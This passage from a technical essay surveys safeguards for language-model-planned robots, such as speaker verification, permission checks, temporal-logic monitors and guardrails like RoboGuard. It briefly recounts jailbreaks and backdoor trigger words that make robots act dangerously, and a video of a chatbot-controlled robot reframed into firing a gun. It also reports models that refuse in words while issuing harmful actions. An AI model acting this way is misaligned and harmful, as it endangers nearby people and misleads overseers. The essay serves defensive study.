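Only the first is mainly a failure of the model's judgement. The Darknavy attack did involve a jailbreak, but the serious mistake was letting a voice agent run administrator commands. A planner that can only call goto, pick, wait_until_cool and handover cannot run them. In the Binghamton case, the person speaking might be entirely innocent, because the danger comes from whoever supplied the model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that this is realistic because many robotics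 companies don't train their own models and may use one from a third party. *Robo-Troj* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) is the team's earlier account of such attacks, and *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a judge model as a defence.

Better refusal training would help against persuasion, but it wouldn't fix the Unitree software, and there's little reason to expect it to remove a planted trigger. An external check on the plan could stop both a persuaded planner and a tampered one, because it examines the planned action, such as what a knife is about to cut, regardless of why the planner chose it. The check might be useless against the Unitree attack, since an attacker with administrator rights can switch off any program on the compromised computer.

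The best-known example of a robot talked out of a refusal is also the least reliable. In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which ChatGPT appears to control a humanoid robot holding a BB gun. Buckley's *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation* describes how the robot declines to shoot the host, then fires once he reframes the request. The article also reports that viewers doubted the video because the host and the robot never share a shot, so somebody else could have fired the gun between cuts. It doesn't explain how a reply from ChatGPT would have made the gun fire.

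Experiments such as *BADROBOT* strongly support the claim that rewording can defeat a refusal, but the video is weak evidence for it. Buckley is wrong to argue that the video shows how easily chatbots go astray even if its makers staged it, because a staged video isn't evidence of how chatbots behave. If the video is genuine, it shows a single attempt, with no record of how many others failed.

### Whether the voice itself matters

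Speech might weaken a refusal if a model's safety training consisted mostly of typed requests. Experiments with chatbots disagree about whether this happens.

*RedVox* (2026) found speech to be the most vulnerable form of input, with 10% to 44% of responses rated unsafe or controversial. In open models, the rate generally rose from text alone, to text with a sound, to speech. Adding silence or noise to a typed request also increased harmful responses, by up to 20% in one model. Since silence adds no words to the request, some of the weakness seems to come from having any audio input.

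Wang and colleagues gave models the same requests in text and in speech, and found that the models refused harmful requests about equally often in both. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found modest differences between text and audio that varied by model. Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio, and Qwen2 to text. The three projects used different models, requests and scoring, any of which could explain the disagreement. All three scored models' responses, but a robot's planner also has to produce actions.

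To settle the question for robots, researchers would have to give one planner the same harmful requests, both typed and spoken by many different people, and compare the resulting plans. No one appears to have run this experiment yet.

The limited evidence suggests that voice matters more for giving people access to a robot than for persuading its planner. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Darknavy researchers Qu, Xu and Xiao describe their Unitree attack as needing "a single spoken/text sentence", so typing worked too. The Binghamton system turned speech into text before planning, so a typed trigger word would presumably have had the same effect. BT6 also changed the robot dog's behaviour by putting instructions in front of its camera. Another Darknavy demonstration ended with a humanoid rushing at a reporter and swinging its fist. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts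 Warn*, Qiao (2025) describes a remote takeover and doesn't mention voice. But a password-protected keyboard would keep out most of the people who can talk to a care-home robot, so defences should concentrate on who is speaking and what that person may request.

### Checking the speaker and confirming the request

Speaker verification compares a new voice with a stored one. A program converts recordings of an authorised nurse into a list of numbers, v, that describes her voice. It converts each new command into a similar list, e, and calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

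s(e, v) = (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖)

The program accepts the speaker if s is at least a threshold τ. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the nurse when she has a cold. A recording or synthetic copy of her voice might pass, so a well-designed system also tests for playback. Even perfect verification would establish only who spoke, so the resident in room 4 could prove her identity and still ask for dangerously hot tea.

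It also matters where the verification result goes. The simplest design adds a label to the transcript, such as "verified" or "unknown", and leaves the planner to take it into account. Steinberg and Gal compared this design with two others. The table gives the share of false warnings that halted the robot, averaged over all the warnings and prompts in their study.

| Model | Operator and bystanders share one unlabelled transcript | Transcript labels the speakers | Operator types, bystanders are transcribed |
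|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

Labels helped one model a great deal, made almost no difference to another and were followed by more false stops in the other two. Giving the operator a separate text channel produced the lowest rate of false stops in all four. A label in a prompt is probably one more piece of text for the planner to weigh, so its effect is uncertain. Verification is more dependable if its result goes to an ordinary program that can block the request.

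That program can enforce permissions by role. In the care home, it might let residents ask for drinks, let nurses send the robot into a bedroom at night, and let an unrecognised voice only stop the robot. In Xiao and Cossovich's system, a rule-based program checks each request before the robot arm moves. It checks that the request is authorised and uses a known function, that the target and destination are clear, that the controller is ready, and that the motion stays within set limits. The VLA that moves the arm receives only the fixed instruction from its training, never the user's own words.

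Some abilities shouldn't be available to anybody. Antipov reports that BT6 found a skill in the Go2's firmware whose name refers to attacking people, and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. No role in a care home needs the skill, so the safest option is to delete it. If the planner can call the command, obstacle avoidance fails one of the conditions for an external guardrail.

Confirmation gives a person a second chance to catch a mistake. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which intercepts each command before the robot acts. It authorises the command, rejects it if nothing can prevent the hazard, or asks a person to clarify if important information is missing. More simply, the arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* passes a command to the planner only if the speaker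 ends with "execute". This prevents accidental commands, such as when two people are chatting about the robot, but it doesn't prevent attacks, because an attacker can also say "execute".

A second channel is stronger because somebody shouting in the corridor can't use it. For example, the robot could show "hand hot tea to the resident in room 4" on the nurse's tablet and wait for her to press a button. The message should come from the skill calls, not the planner's spoken reply, because Zhang and colleagues found that a model can refuse in words while still issuing the harmful action. But a nurse who has to approve forty cups of tea a day will soon approve them without reading the messages, so the home should reserve confirmation for the few requests that need it.

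Stopping the robot should be easier than starting it. Xiao and Cossovich run their stop-word detector on a local computer connected directly to the arm's controller, so it needs neither the network nor the language model. It stopped the arm in all 20 trials, typically 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. A gripper moving at 1 m/s could travel up to 21 cm in that time, and further while the person was still speaking. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A voice stop helps somebody who can't reach a button, but it doesn't replace a physical emergency stop, which works in a noisy room and for people who can't speak. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models* resumes when the user says "okay", which anyone nearby might say for some other reason, so a care home would do better to require a verified voice or a button to restart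 it.

### "The tea is cold"

Suppose a visitor spends ten minutes convincing the planner that the resident in room 4 has always liked her tea scalding. The planner eventually gives in and leaves out the wait:

```
goto(kitchen)
pick(tea)
goto(room_4)
handover(tea, resident)
```

A check outside the planner reads these four lines and an entry in the scene model, hot(tea) = true. It blocks the last step under the home's hot-drink rule. The check doesn't take the conversation as input, so the result would be the same whether the visitor had been charming or threatening.

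Suppose the visitor says "the tea is cold". If the robot stores this as the fact hot(tea) = false, the same four lines pass the check. The check has applied its rule correctly to a false entry, and nobody has jailbroken the planner. The visitor may even be sincere, having looked at a different cup. "There's nobody in the bathroom" could stop the privacy rule from applying in the same way. "I'm the nurse" could do the same to the rule about residents, if the robot then records the person taking the cup as staff.

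The robot can guard against this by storing the source of each entry:

```
hot(tea) = true    source: temperature sensor, 14:02
hot(tea) = false   source: speech, speaker unknown, 14:03
```

The check can then let speech add a restriction but never remove one. If somebody says the tea is hot, the robot can act on the warning immediately, since a mistake would only delay the tea by a few minutes. If somebody says it is cold, the robot measures the temperature again or asks the nurse to confirm on her tablet. Steinberg and Gal found that false warnings had little effect when the models could compare them with the camera image, which gives some indirect support for relying on sensors. A mischievous visitor could still delay the robot by inventing hazards, but a delay is much less harmful than a burn.

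The programs that read the sensors must assign the source labels, and the planner must not be able to write them. Otherwise the planner could record a visitor's remark that the tea is cold as the robot's own observation. A system that transcribes speech first can label every transcript as speech before the planner receives it. This is harder when the planner receives audio directly, because anything it writes about the room might be based on something a visitor said.

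## Checking a plan against formal rules

Programs that check a robot's plan against formal rules vary in complexity. The simplest contain only a list of permitted skills. More elaborate ones, called monitors, follow the robot's actions one by one and report when the robot is about to break a rule.

### Permitted skills

A robot can't call a skill it doesn't have. If a visitor persuades the planner to write unlock(front_door), the care-home robot does nothing, because it has no function by that name. This protection is weaker when the planner writes program code instead of skill calls, as in Code as Policies, because the developer must also restrict what the code can do.

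A list of skill names can't distinguish goto(kitchen) from goto(bathroom), so a home that removed goto to protect privacy would also stop its robot from bringing tea. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each skill a manifest, a machine-readable record of its inputs, the conditions that must hold before it runs, its expected result, the permission it needs, its risk level and how to undo it. The manifest also lists the settings where the skill may run, since an action that is harmless in simulation may need approval on a real robot.

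Two checks use this record. An admission check decides whether the robot may use the skill at all in its current setting, and a policy check examines the particular call. The policy check can allow the call, deny it, pass it to a person or change it, for instance by lowering the speed of a grasp near people. In one set of simulated trials, the full system stopped 97.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 50.9% without the admission check and 56.7% without the policy check.

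Permissions of this kind apply to one call at a time. The call handover(tea) uses a permitted skill on a permitted object, but it is dangerous if the tea is still hot. Preventing this requires a way to write rules about the order of events.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds such rules from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as cool(tea) or at(kitchen). It combines them using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and a few operators for time.

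| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the next step |
| G φ | always | φ holds at every step from now on |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | the same as until, except that ψ may never hold, in which case φ must hold throughout |

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial, define these operators over the sequence of situations the robot passes through. The formula φ U ψ holds at step i if there is a step j ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j. The other operators follow from it:

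F φ = true U φ

G φ = ¬F ¬φ

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

The formula ¬handover(tea) U cool(tea) forbids the robot from handing over the tea before it cools, but it also requires the tea to cool eventually. If a nurse drank the tea hot, it would never cool, and the robot would break the rule without having done anything. Replacing U with W removes the second requirement, so the robot only has to avoid handing over the tea before it cools.

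Researchers also confuse U and W. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its translation method with the sentence "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", which it writes with U. Taken literally, the formula requires the robot to put the fish in the fridge even if nobody wants the pie. Elsewhere, the paper uses W for sentences of this type.

### Stepping through the tea errand

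Suppose the home writes its hot-drink rule as

(¬handover(tea)) W cool(tea)

or, in words, "don't hand over the tea until it is cool". To enforce the rule, a program converts the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with instructions for moving between them. This formula needs three:

- *waiting*: the tea hasn't cooled and the robot hasn't handed it over;
- *satisfied*: the tea has cooled, so nothing that happens later can break the rule;
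- *broken*: the robot handed over the tea before it had cooled.

The monitor starts in *waiting* and reads both propositions at each step. If cool(tea) is true, it moves to *satisfied*. If cool(tea) is false and handover(tea) is true, it moves to *broken*. If both are false, it stays in *waiting*. It never leaves *satisfied* or *broken*.

The resident is in the lounge this time, and the planner has forgotten to let the tea cool.

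| Step | Skill call | handover(tea) | cool(tea) | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(kitchen) | false | false | waiting |
| 2 | pick(tea) | false | false | waiting |
| 3 | goto(lounge) | false | false | waiting |
| 4 | handover(tea) | true | false | broken |

The plan fails at step four, the handover. If the planner inserts wait_until_cool(tea) after step two, cool(tea) becomes true, the monitor moves to *satisfied*, and the handover passes as step five.

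A monitor that reads the whole plan in advance can reject a faulty plan before the robot leaves for the kitchen, while a monitor that receives one call at a time finds the fault only when the robot is already in the lounge with a scalding cup of tea. Both monitors must predict what each call will do before the robot makes it, so someone has to specify that wait_until_cool makes cool(tea) true.

A monitor can also work without an automaton, by rewriting the formula after each step so that it covers only what the robot still has to do. This method is called progression. For weak until, the rewriting rule is

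φ W ψ becomes ψ ∨ (φ ∧ (φ W ψ))

where the monitor replaces the φ and ψ outside the inner brackets with their present values. After each of the first three steps, the result is false ∨ (true ∧ rule), which is simply the original rule. At step four it is false ∨ (false ∧ rule), which is false, so the monitor blocks the handover. If the tea has cooled, the result is true and the monitor has nothing left to check.

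The choice between the methods matters for a home with many rules, because the work of building an automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. For formulas without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more test cases than automata, which ran out of time on large formulas. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast, so it is the better choice for a short list of rules.

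### A correct check of the wrong rule

The tea cools, the robot carries it to the lounge, and the resident complains that it is now too cold. A nurse warms it in the microwave and puts it back on the table. The robot picks it up and hands it over while it is scalding.

The monitor allows this. It moved to *satisfied* when the tea first cooled, and it never leaves that state. There is no bug in the program, because the formula forbids only a handover before the tea has cooled once. The home actually wanted this rule:

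G(handover(tea) → cool(tea))

The formula requires the tea to be cool whenever the robot hands it over. Its monitor doesn't need to store earlier steps, because it checks the temperature at every handover. The new rule also implies the old one, because if the tea is cool at every handover, no handover can happen before the tea first cools.

Other rules do need a memory. Suppose the resident in room 9 has a stomach infection, and the robot must not enter the kitchen after visiting her until somebody has disinfected it:

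G(at(room_9) → (¬at(kitchen) W disinfected))

The weak until is inside an always, so the rule applies again after each visit. But "disinfected" must be true only at the moment somebody cleans the robot. Otherwise the mistake with the tea can happen again, because if the scene model still contains disinfected = true from yesterday, the rule lets the robot go straight from room 9 to the kitchen.

Specialists make such mistakes in print. In a formula for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor, Tumova and colleagues write that requirement as ¬G epoxy. This means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot could satisfy it by leaving the floor once. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of example translations to learn from. In one of them, the English sentence forbids going to B before picking up A, but the formula forbids picking up A before going to B. Neither mistake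 undermines its paper's main argument, but a monitor would have enforced both formulas as written.

### Rules that something must eventually happen

The hot-drink rule is a *safety property*, which means that any violation happens at a definite moment and no later action can repair it. A monitor can enforce such a rule by blocking the action that would break it. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, without specifying when.

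Suppose the home gives the robot skills for opening and closing the fridge, so that it can fetch milk. The robot must close the fridge after opening it:

G(open(fridge) → F ¬open(fridge))

While the fridge is open, the robot hasn't permanently broken this rule, because it could still close the door at the next step. The monitor therefore has no particular action to block. It can only prevent the robot from finishing the errand with the door open.

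A monitor must distinguish a violation the robot can still repair from one it can't. Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts, based on what has happened so far and every way the run could continue.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Nothing later can break the rule | The original hot-drink rule, once the tea has cooled | Stop checking |
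| Currently satisfied | The rule holds now, but the robot could still break it | The fridge rule while the door is closed | Let the robot continue or finish |
| Currently violated | The rule doesn't hold yet, but the robot could still satisfy it | The fridge rule while the door is open | Let the robot continue, but not finish |
| Permanently violated | Nothing later can repair it | A handover of scalding tea | Block the action that would lead here |

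Yang and colleagues show a robot in this position. It had to deliver a book to a shelf under ten rules. After shelving the book it tried to stop, but the monitor blocked it because the rules also required it to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. It did both and tried to stop again, but the monitor blocked it because it had been in the hallway, and the rules therefore required it to visit the statue. It was able to finish after that visit.

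Blocking the robot from finishing while the fridge is open doesn't ensure that the fridge gets closed, because the planner may keep proposing other actions or the battery may run out first. The monitor should check the planner's announcement that the errand is over, but the emergency stop should bypass the monitor, since a person who presses it needs the robot to halt even if the fridge is open.

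A deadline makes the rule easier to enforce. Metric temporal logic, an extension of LTL that Tumova and colleagues describe, attaches time limits to the operators. With F[0, 60 s] in place of F, the robot must close the door within a minute. This makes the fridge rule a safety property, because a robot that leaves the door open breaks the rule at a definite moment. The monitor can then raise an alarm, or reject a long errand that would leave too little time. Signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities such as distance. For the home's 0.5 m rule, it can give the smallest margin over a whole journey. A robot whose closest approach to anyone was 0.6 m kept the rule by 0.1 m.

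Rules can also conflict, even when each one is sensible. Suppose a robot that picks up a used cup must eventually take it to the kitchen, and must stay out of the kitchen after it closes for the night. At 11 p.m. the planner proposes picking up a cup in the lounge. A monitor for the cup rule alone would allow this because the robot could still go to the kitchen later, and a monitor for the kitchen rule alone would allow it because the lounge isn't the kitchen. But once the robot holds the cup, it can no longer satisfy both rules. A monitor that joins the rules into one formula detects this and blocks the pick. However, the joined formula is longer and may be too slow to turn into an automaton.

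### Safety Chip

Yang and colleagues built one of the first monitors of this kind for robots that plan with a language model. The monitor, which they called a safety chip, is software that works in four stages.

A person writes the rules in English. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to objects and places, and the system matches each to an entry in its vocabulary. GPT-4 then translates the sentence into a formal rule, with letters in place of those phrases, so "don't go to the lounge until you go to the kitchen" has the same form as any other "don't go to B until you go to A".

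In expert verification, someone who knows LTL reads each formula and confirms or corrects it. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

The system joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton. The planner proposes one action at a time, and a monitor blocks any that would make the rules impossible to satisfy.

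In re-prompting, GPT-4 writes a short explanation of which rule the rejected action would have broken, and the system adds it to the planner's prompt. If the planner received only a rejection, it would probably propose the same action again, because nothing in its input would have changed. The language model has no part in deciding whether there was a violation.

The team tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. In the Four Room tests, the rules concerned only the order in which the robot could visit rooms. The manipulation tests added objects and appliances. The safety rate is the share of runs in which the robot never broke a rule, and the success rate is the share in which it completed the task.

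| System | Four Room: safety | Four Room: success | Manipulation: safety | Manipulation: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Monitor, unverified formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Monitor, expert-verified formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the planner's prompt works less well than using a monitor, and vague English explains little of that gap. Even after experts rewrote the English rules to match the verified formulas, the planner with rules in its prompt followed them in only 54% of Four Room runs and 62% of manipulation runs.

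The unverified formulas reduced task completion as well as safety. In the Four Room tests, the success rate fell to 76% because the monitor was enforcing rules that GPT-4 had mistranslated. In a care home, such an error could stop a robot from bringing a resident her tea.

The team then tested a real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. It had two tasks, with up to ten rules each. The planner with rules in its prompt had a safety rate of 34%, and the monitor with verified formulas had 100%. Both had a success rate of 98%. The prompted planner kept the rules 75% of the time when there were fewer of them, but never when there were more than five. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The prompted planner tried to do it anyway, while the system with the monitor stopped without breaking a rule.

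The planner results are out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Google's own tests of Gemini Robotics ER 2 suggest that a current planner would follow far more of the rules in its prompt, although the tests differ. The monitor's score should be less dated because it doesn't depend on how good the planner is.

### What the 100% assumes

The perfect score needs several things to be true:

- The monitor always has the correct value of every proposition. In VirtualHome, the simulator supplied these values.
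- The monitor correctly predicts what each action will do.
- The formulas mean what the people who wrote the rules intended.
- The hardware does what the software tells it to do. For the Spot tests, the team explicitly assumed no mechanical failure.

Given these assumptions, a working monitor is almost certain to score 100%, because it blocks every action that would break a rule. The score confirms that the program works, but it doesn't measure how safe the robot would be in a home. The 98% success rate is more informative, because a planner could well have gotten stuck when its actions were constantly rejected. The 94% for unverified formulas is also useful, because it shows the effect of translation errors.

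Many of the rules were also arbitrary, such as "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". They are a fair test of whether a system obeys its instructions, but not of whether anybody would think of the right rules for a kettle, a bath or a person who is unsteady on their feet.

Predicting the effect of an action is hard because the action can trigger rules before it finishes. In one log that Yang and colleagues print, the robot's command was to walk to the bedside table. On the way it passed the lamp and went through the hallway, and each of these triggered a duty under the rules. The monitor detected both because it tracked the propositions during actions as well as between them. A monitor that recorded only the destination would have missed them. Similarly, the care home's goto(lounge) might take the robot through a room it should not enter, so the monitor needs the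 route as well as the destination.

### What later systems added

*LogicGuard* (2025) applies the same basic method to household tasks and to a long diamond-mining task in Minecraft. It checks each pair of situation and proposed action against an automaton built from LTL rules.

A rejected plan wastes time even when the planner corrects it on the next attempt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces the rules while the model is writing, so that it can't produce a forbidden tool call. The paper reports 100% conformance and no harm across several benchmarks. As with the safety chip's score, full conformance doesn't ensure safety if the rules themselves are flawed.

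*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) leaves less of the planning to the language model. The model helps turn a person's instructions into goals and constraints, and a conventional planning program searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the LTL rules. The system then monitors the robot as it carries out the plan. Such a robot is less likely to propose scalding tea, but it can only perform actions that someone has described to the planning program in advance.

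*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to step in earlier. From records of past runs, it learns how often the system moves from one situation to another, and from these frequencies it estimates the chance of staying safe:

p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · p(s′)

Here P(s → s′) is the learned chance of moving from situation s to s′, and p is zero in any unsafe situation. Suppose a robot holding hot tea beside a resident has put the cup down in 80% of past cases and handed it over in 20%. If putting it down is always safe and handing it over is unsafe, p is 0.8. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene before the planner proposed the handover. The monitor's weakness is that it relies on past runs, and a jailbroken planner may behave in ways those runs don't contain.

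Even with these changes, somebody still has to write a correct rule about the right objects. Ravichandran and colleagues have a model generate the rules for each scene, which saves labour but brings back the risk of mistranslation.

### AgentSpec: rules without temporal logic

Few care-home managers will learn LTL. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language that is closer to how people usually state rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that makes the program look at it), a set of conditions and an enforcement (what the program does if all the conditions are true). The hot-drink rule might look like this in simplified form:

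```
rule @hot_drink
trigger handover
check !is_cool
enforce invoke_action(wait_until_cool)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Whenever the planner proposes a handover, the program checks whether the drink is still hot and, if it is, makes the robot wait. The conditions describe the violation, so omitting the exclamation mark produces a rule that stops only the safe handovers.

A particular action, a change in the surroundings or the planner's attempt to finish can trigger a rule. Another way to handle the fridge is therefore a rule that runs when the planner tries to finish. It could check whether the door is open and, if so, run the close skill itself, which is better than blocking the planner from finishing and relying on it to work out why.

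The program can enforce a rule in four ways, by stopping the task, running a predefined action, asking a person, or asking the language model to examine its own plan and suggest a correction. The last option returns the decision to the planner, so it doesn't protect against a speaker who has already persuaded the planner, but the other three would still work. The rules' conditions need similar care because the rule language lets them depend on the user's instruction as well as the robot's actions.

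Wang and colleagues tested the language on household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, which pairs hazardous tasks with harmless counterparts. Without the rules, the share of hazardous tasks the robot completed ranged from 0% for liquid damage to 78.57% for breaking and dropping things. With the rules, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

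The team wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. The zeros therefore show that the language can express those rules and that the program enforces them, but not how well the rules would work on hazards the team hadn't read about. However, the team needed only 12 rules for 250 cases, and one rule covered 96 of those cases. That rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so it would presumably also stop the robot from watering a plant that isn't on the list.

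Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, using a tenth of the hazardous cases as examples. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. By the usual definitions, nearly everything these rules stopped was unsafe, but they missed about three in ten unsafe cases. The paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the recall, so 70.96% is safer to rely on for that share. Some of the errors are common in ordinary rule-writing. The model turned a vague instruction about pouring into a ban on all pouring, and its rule about what may go on a stove missed a kettle full of wine.

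Speed is no obstacle. Evaluating the conditions took about 1.1 milliseconds on average, compared with almost ten seconds for the robot's whole task.

### Monitoring during execution

A plan can be safe when the monitor approves it and unsafe a minute later. For example, goto(bathroom) passes if the bathroom is empty, but a resident may go in while the robot is still in the corridor. A monitor that runs only between skills won't check the call again until the robot has arrived.

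Qin and colleagues follow their admission and policy checks with an execution watcher, which reads sensor and controller signals while a skill is running. It looks for excessive force or speed, too many retries, entry into a forbidden area, people coming close, and skills that end without the expected result. If it finds a problem, the system can pause or stop the robot, try to recover, or hand control to a person. The system also logs the planner's proposals and the result of each check, which would help a care home, for example, work out why a resident was burned.

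Recovery may mean retrying a limited number of times, switching to a slower mode or rolling back to an earlier safe state. Rollback in a computer program restores the old data exactly, but a robot can only take further actions to make the situation safe again. For example, it can undo pick(tea) by putting the cup down, but it can't undo a handover once the resident has taken a sip. The manifest therefore records whether and how the system can reverse each skill, and the strictest checks should come before the irreversible ones.

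The team tested the design in 1,000 simulated trials with a robot arm on a mobile base.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions stopped before they began | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 90.7% |
| Successful rollbacks | 53.3% |
| Cases of a person coming too close that the watcher detected | 24.8% |

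With the watcher switched off, the system detected no violations during execution and the robot always continued unsafely. Without the recovery component, successful recoveries fell to 31.1%. Both results support monitoring after the plan has passed, though the first is unsurprising because a system without a watcher had little means of detecting violations.

The 61.3% detection rate is a weaker finding. Each time the researchers injected a violation, the simulated watcher drew a random number instead of analysing sensor data, and its chance of detecting the violation was a sensitivity they had set in advance. The sensitivities for the four simulated settings were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.6, so the detection rate mostly reflects the values the researchers chose. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repeat the test at other sensitivities. At the highest sensitivity,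 the watcher detected 96.4% of violations and the robot never continued unsafely. They warn that higher sensitivity would cause more false alarms, but they don't report how many.

The 24.8% for people largely reflects the mix of simulated settings. The watcher looked for people only in the setting that humans share with the robot, and ignored them by design in the others. In a care home, people would always share the space with the robot, so this average is a poor guide to how the watcher would perform there.

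Violations often last longer than one check, which gives the watcher several chances. If each check has an independent chance s of detecting a violation, the chance of detecting it within k checks is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s = 0.6 and three checks, this is 93.6%. Real checks are rarely independent, though. A camera that can't see a resident behind a door will probably miss her at the next check too.

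Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot's hardware without passing both the admission and policy checks. The proof assumes that the hardware accepts commands only through those checks, so it doesn't apply to a robot whose middleware lets the planner bypass them.

The monitor can also crash, in which case this design halts the robot by default. Engineers call this failing closed. It is sensible for a robot about to enter an occupied bathroom, but a robot that halts in a fire exit with a tray of hot drinks will block the exit until someone moves it.

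## Turning general rules into constraints for a particular scene

A care home manager is far more likely to write "never harm anyone" than G(handover(tea) → cool(tea)). A monitor can't check the manager's sentence, because it doesn't specify a skill, object or place. It can check the formula, but the formula covers only one drink. With 40 residents and 200 things the robot could carry, there are 8,000 possible handovers, and the danger of each may depend on how warm a cup is or how steady a resident's hands are that morning. Nobody can write formulas for all these cases in advance, especially for a building the robot hasn't mapped yet.

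Roboticists call turning a general rule into constraints on the particular objects, places and people in a scene "grounding". Grounding requires everyday knowledge, for example that a robot parked in front of a fire door blocks it, so designers often use a language model to do it. The safety system then relies on a language model again, and that model may have the same weaknesses as the planner.

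### How RoboGuard writes its constraints

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, is the guardrail that does not pass the user's words to its second model. They call this model the root-of-trust LLM, after the computer security term for a component that everything else has to rely on.

The designer prepares two texts before the robot starts work: a list of general rules, r₁ to rₙ, and a description of the robot. While the robot is running, the root-of-trust model receives both texts along with the current scene model. It reasons in writing about how each rule applies to the scene, then writes one LTL formula per rule. The system joins the formulas with "and":

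φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The next stage uses no language model. A conventional program checks the plan against φ_safe with an automaton, as in the previous section.

Suppose the care home gives RoboGuard three rules: never harm anyone, respect people's privacy, and keep emergency exits clear. The scene model contains these entries:

```
places:   kitchen, corridor, room_4, bathroom, fire_exit
objects:  tea (in kitchen, hot)
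people:   resident (in room_4), resident_2 (in bathroom)
```

For the first rule, the model might reason that the tea is hot, that handover would put it in somebody's hands, and that the robot has a skill for letting it cool. For the second, it might connect privacy with the occupied bathroom. For the third, it needs the robot description, because a wheeled robot that stops at the fire door is an obstacle and a small drone might not be. It could then write:

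φ₁ = G(handover(tea) → cool(tea))

φ₂ = G ¬goto(bathroom)

φ₃ = G ¬goto(fire_exit)

If a visitor persuades the planner to leave out the wait, the plan fails at handover(tea, resident) because that step breaks φ₁. The rules didn't mention tea, heat or handing things over. The language model connected these to the rules, and the visitor had no way to communicate with it.

The second formula bans the robot from the bathroom altogether, so it will be out of date once resident_2 leaves. RoboGuard can correct this because it runs in the robot's control loop and keeps reasoning over the scene model as it changes. Alternatively, a conditional formula, G(occupied(bathroom) → ¬goto(bathroom)), stays correct after she leaves as long as something keeps "occupied" up to date.

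*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* presents a rival system, RuleGraph, whose rules are all conditional and written in ordinary English. Its example, "never touch a person while holding a knife", is much more useful than a ban on touching people. When several objects share a hazard, RuleGraph writes one rule with a placeholder, so a rule about hot drinks could cover every cup in the kitchen.

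Grounding also takes time. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that RoboGuard added 7.59 seconds of processing per household task to the planner's own time. That delay is reasonable when someone asks for a cup of tea, but far too long when a person steps in front of the robot. Because the constraints don't depend on the request, a robot could prepare them whenever the scene changes, before anyone makes a request.

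### A proof about the formula

Ravichandran and colleagues' theorem covers the second stage. Any plan that leaves the guardrail satisfies φ_safe. To see how much this guarantees, let φ* be the formula a careful expert would have written for the same scene, and let w be a plan. With ⊨ meaning "satisfies" and ⊭ "does not satisfy", a dangerous plan gets through when

w ⊨ φ_safe and w ⊭ φ*

The theorem doesn't prove that φ_safe and φ* forbid the same things. No theorem about the checking program could, because the difference arises when the language model interprets the rules and the scene.

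*Safe Task Completion* gives an example from its own tests of RoboGuard. In a scene with an oven, the root-of-trust model wrote a formula equivalent to

G ¬switchoff(oven)

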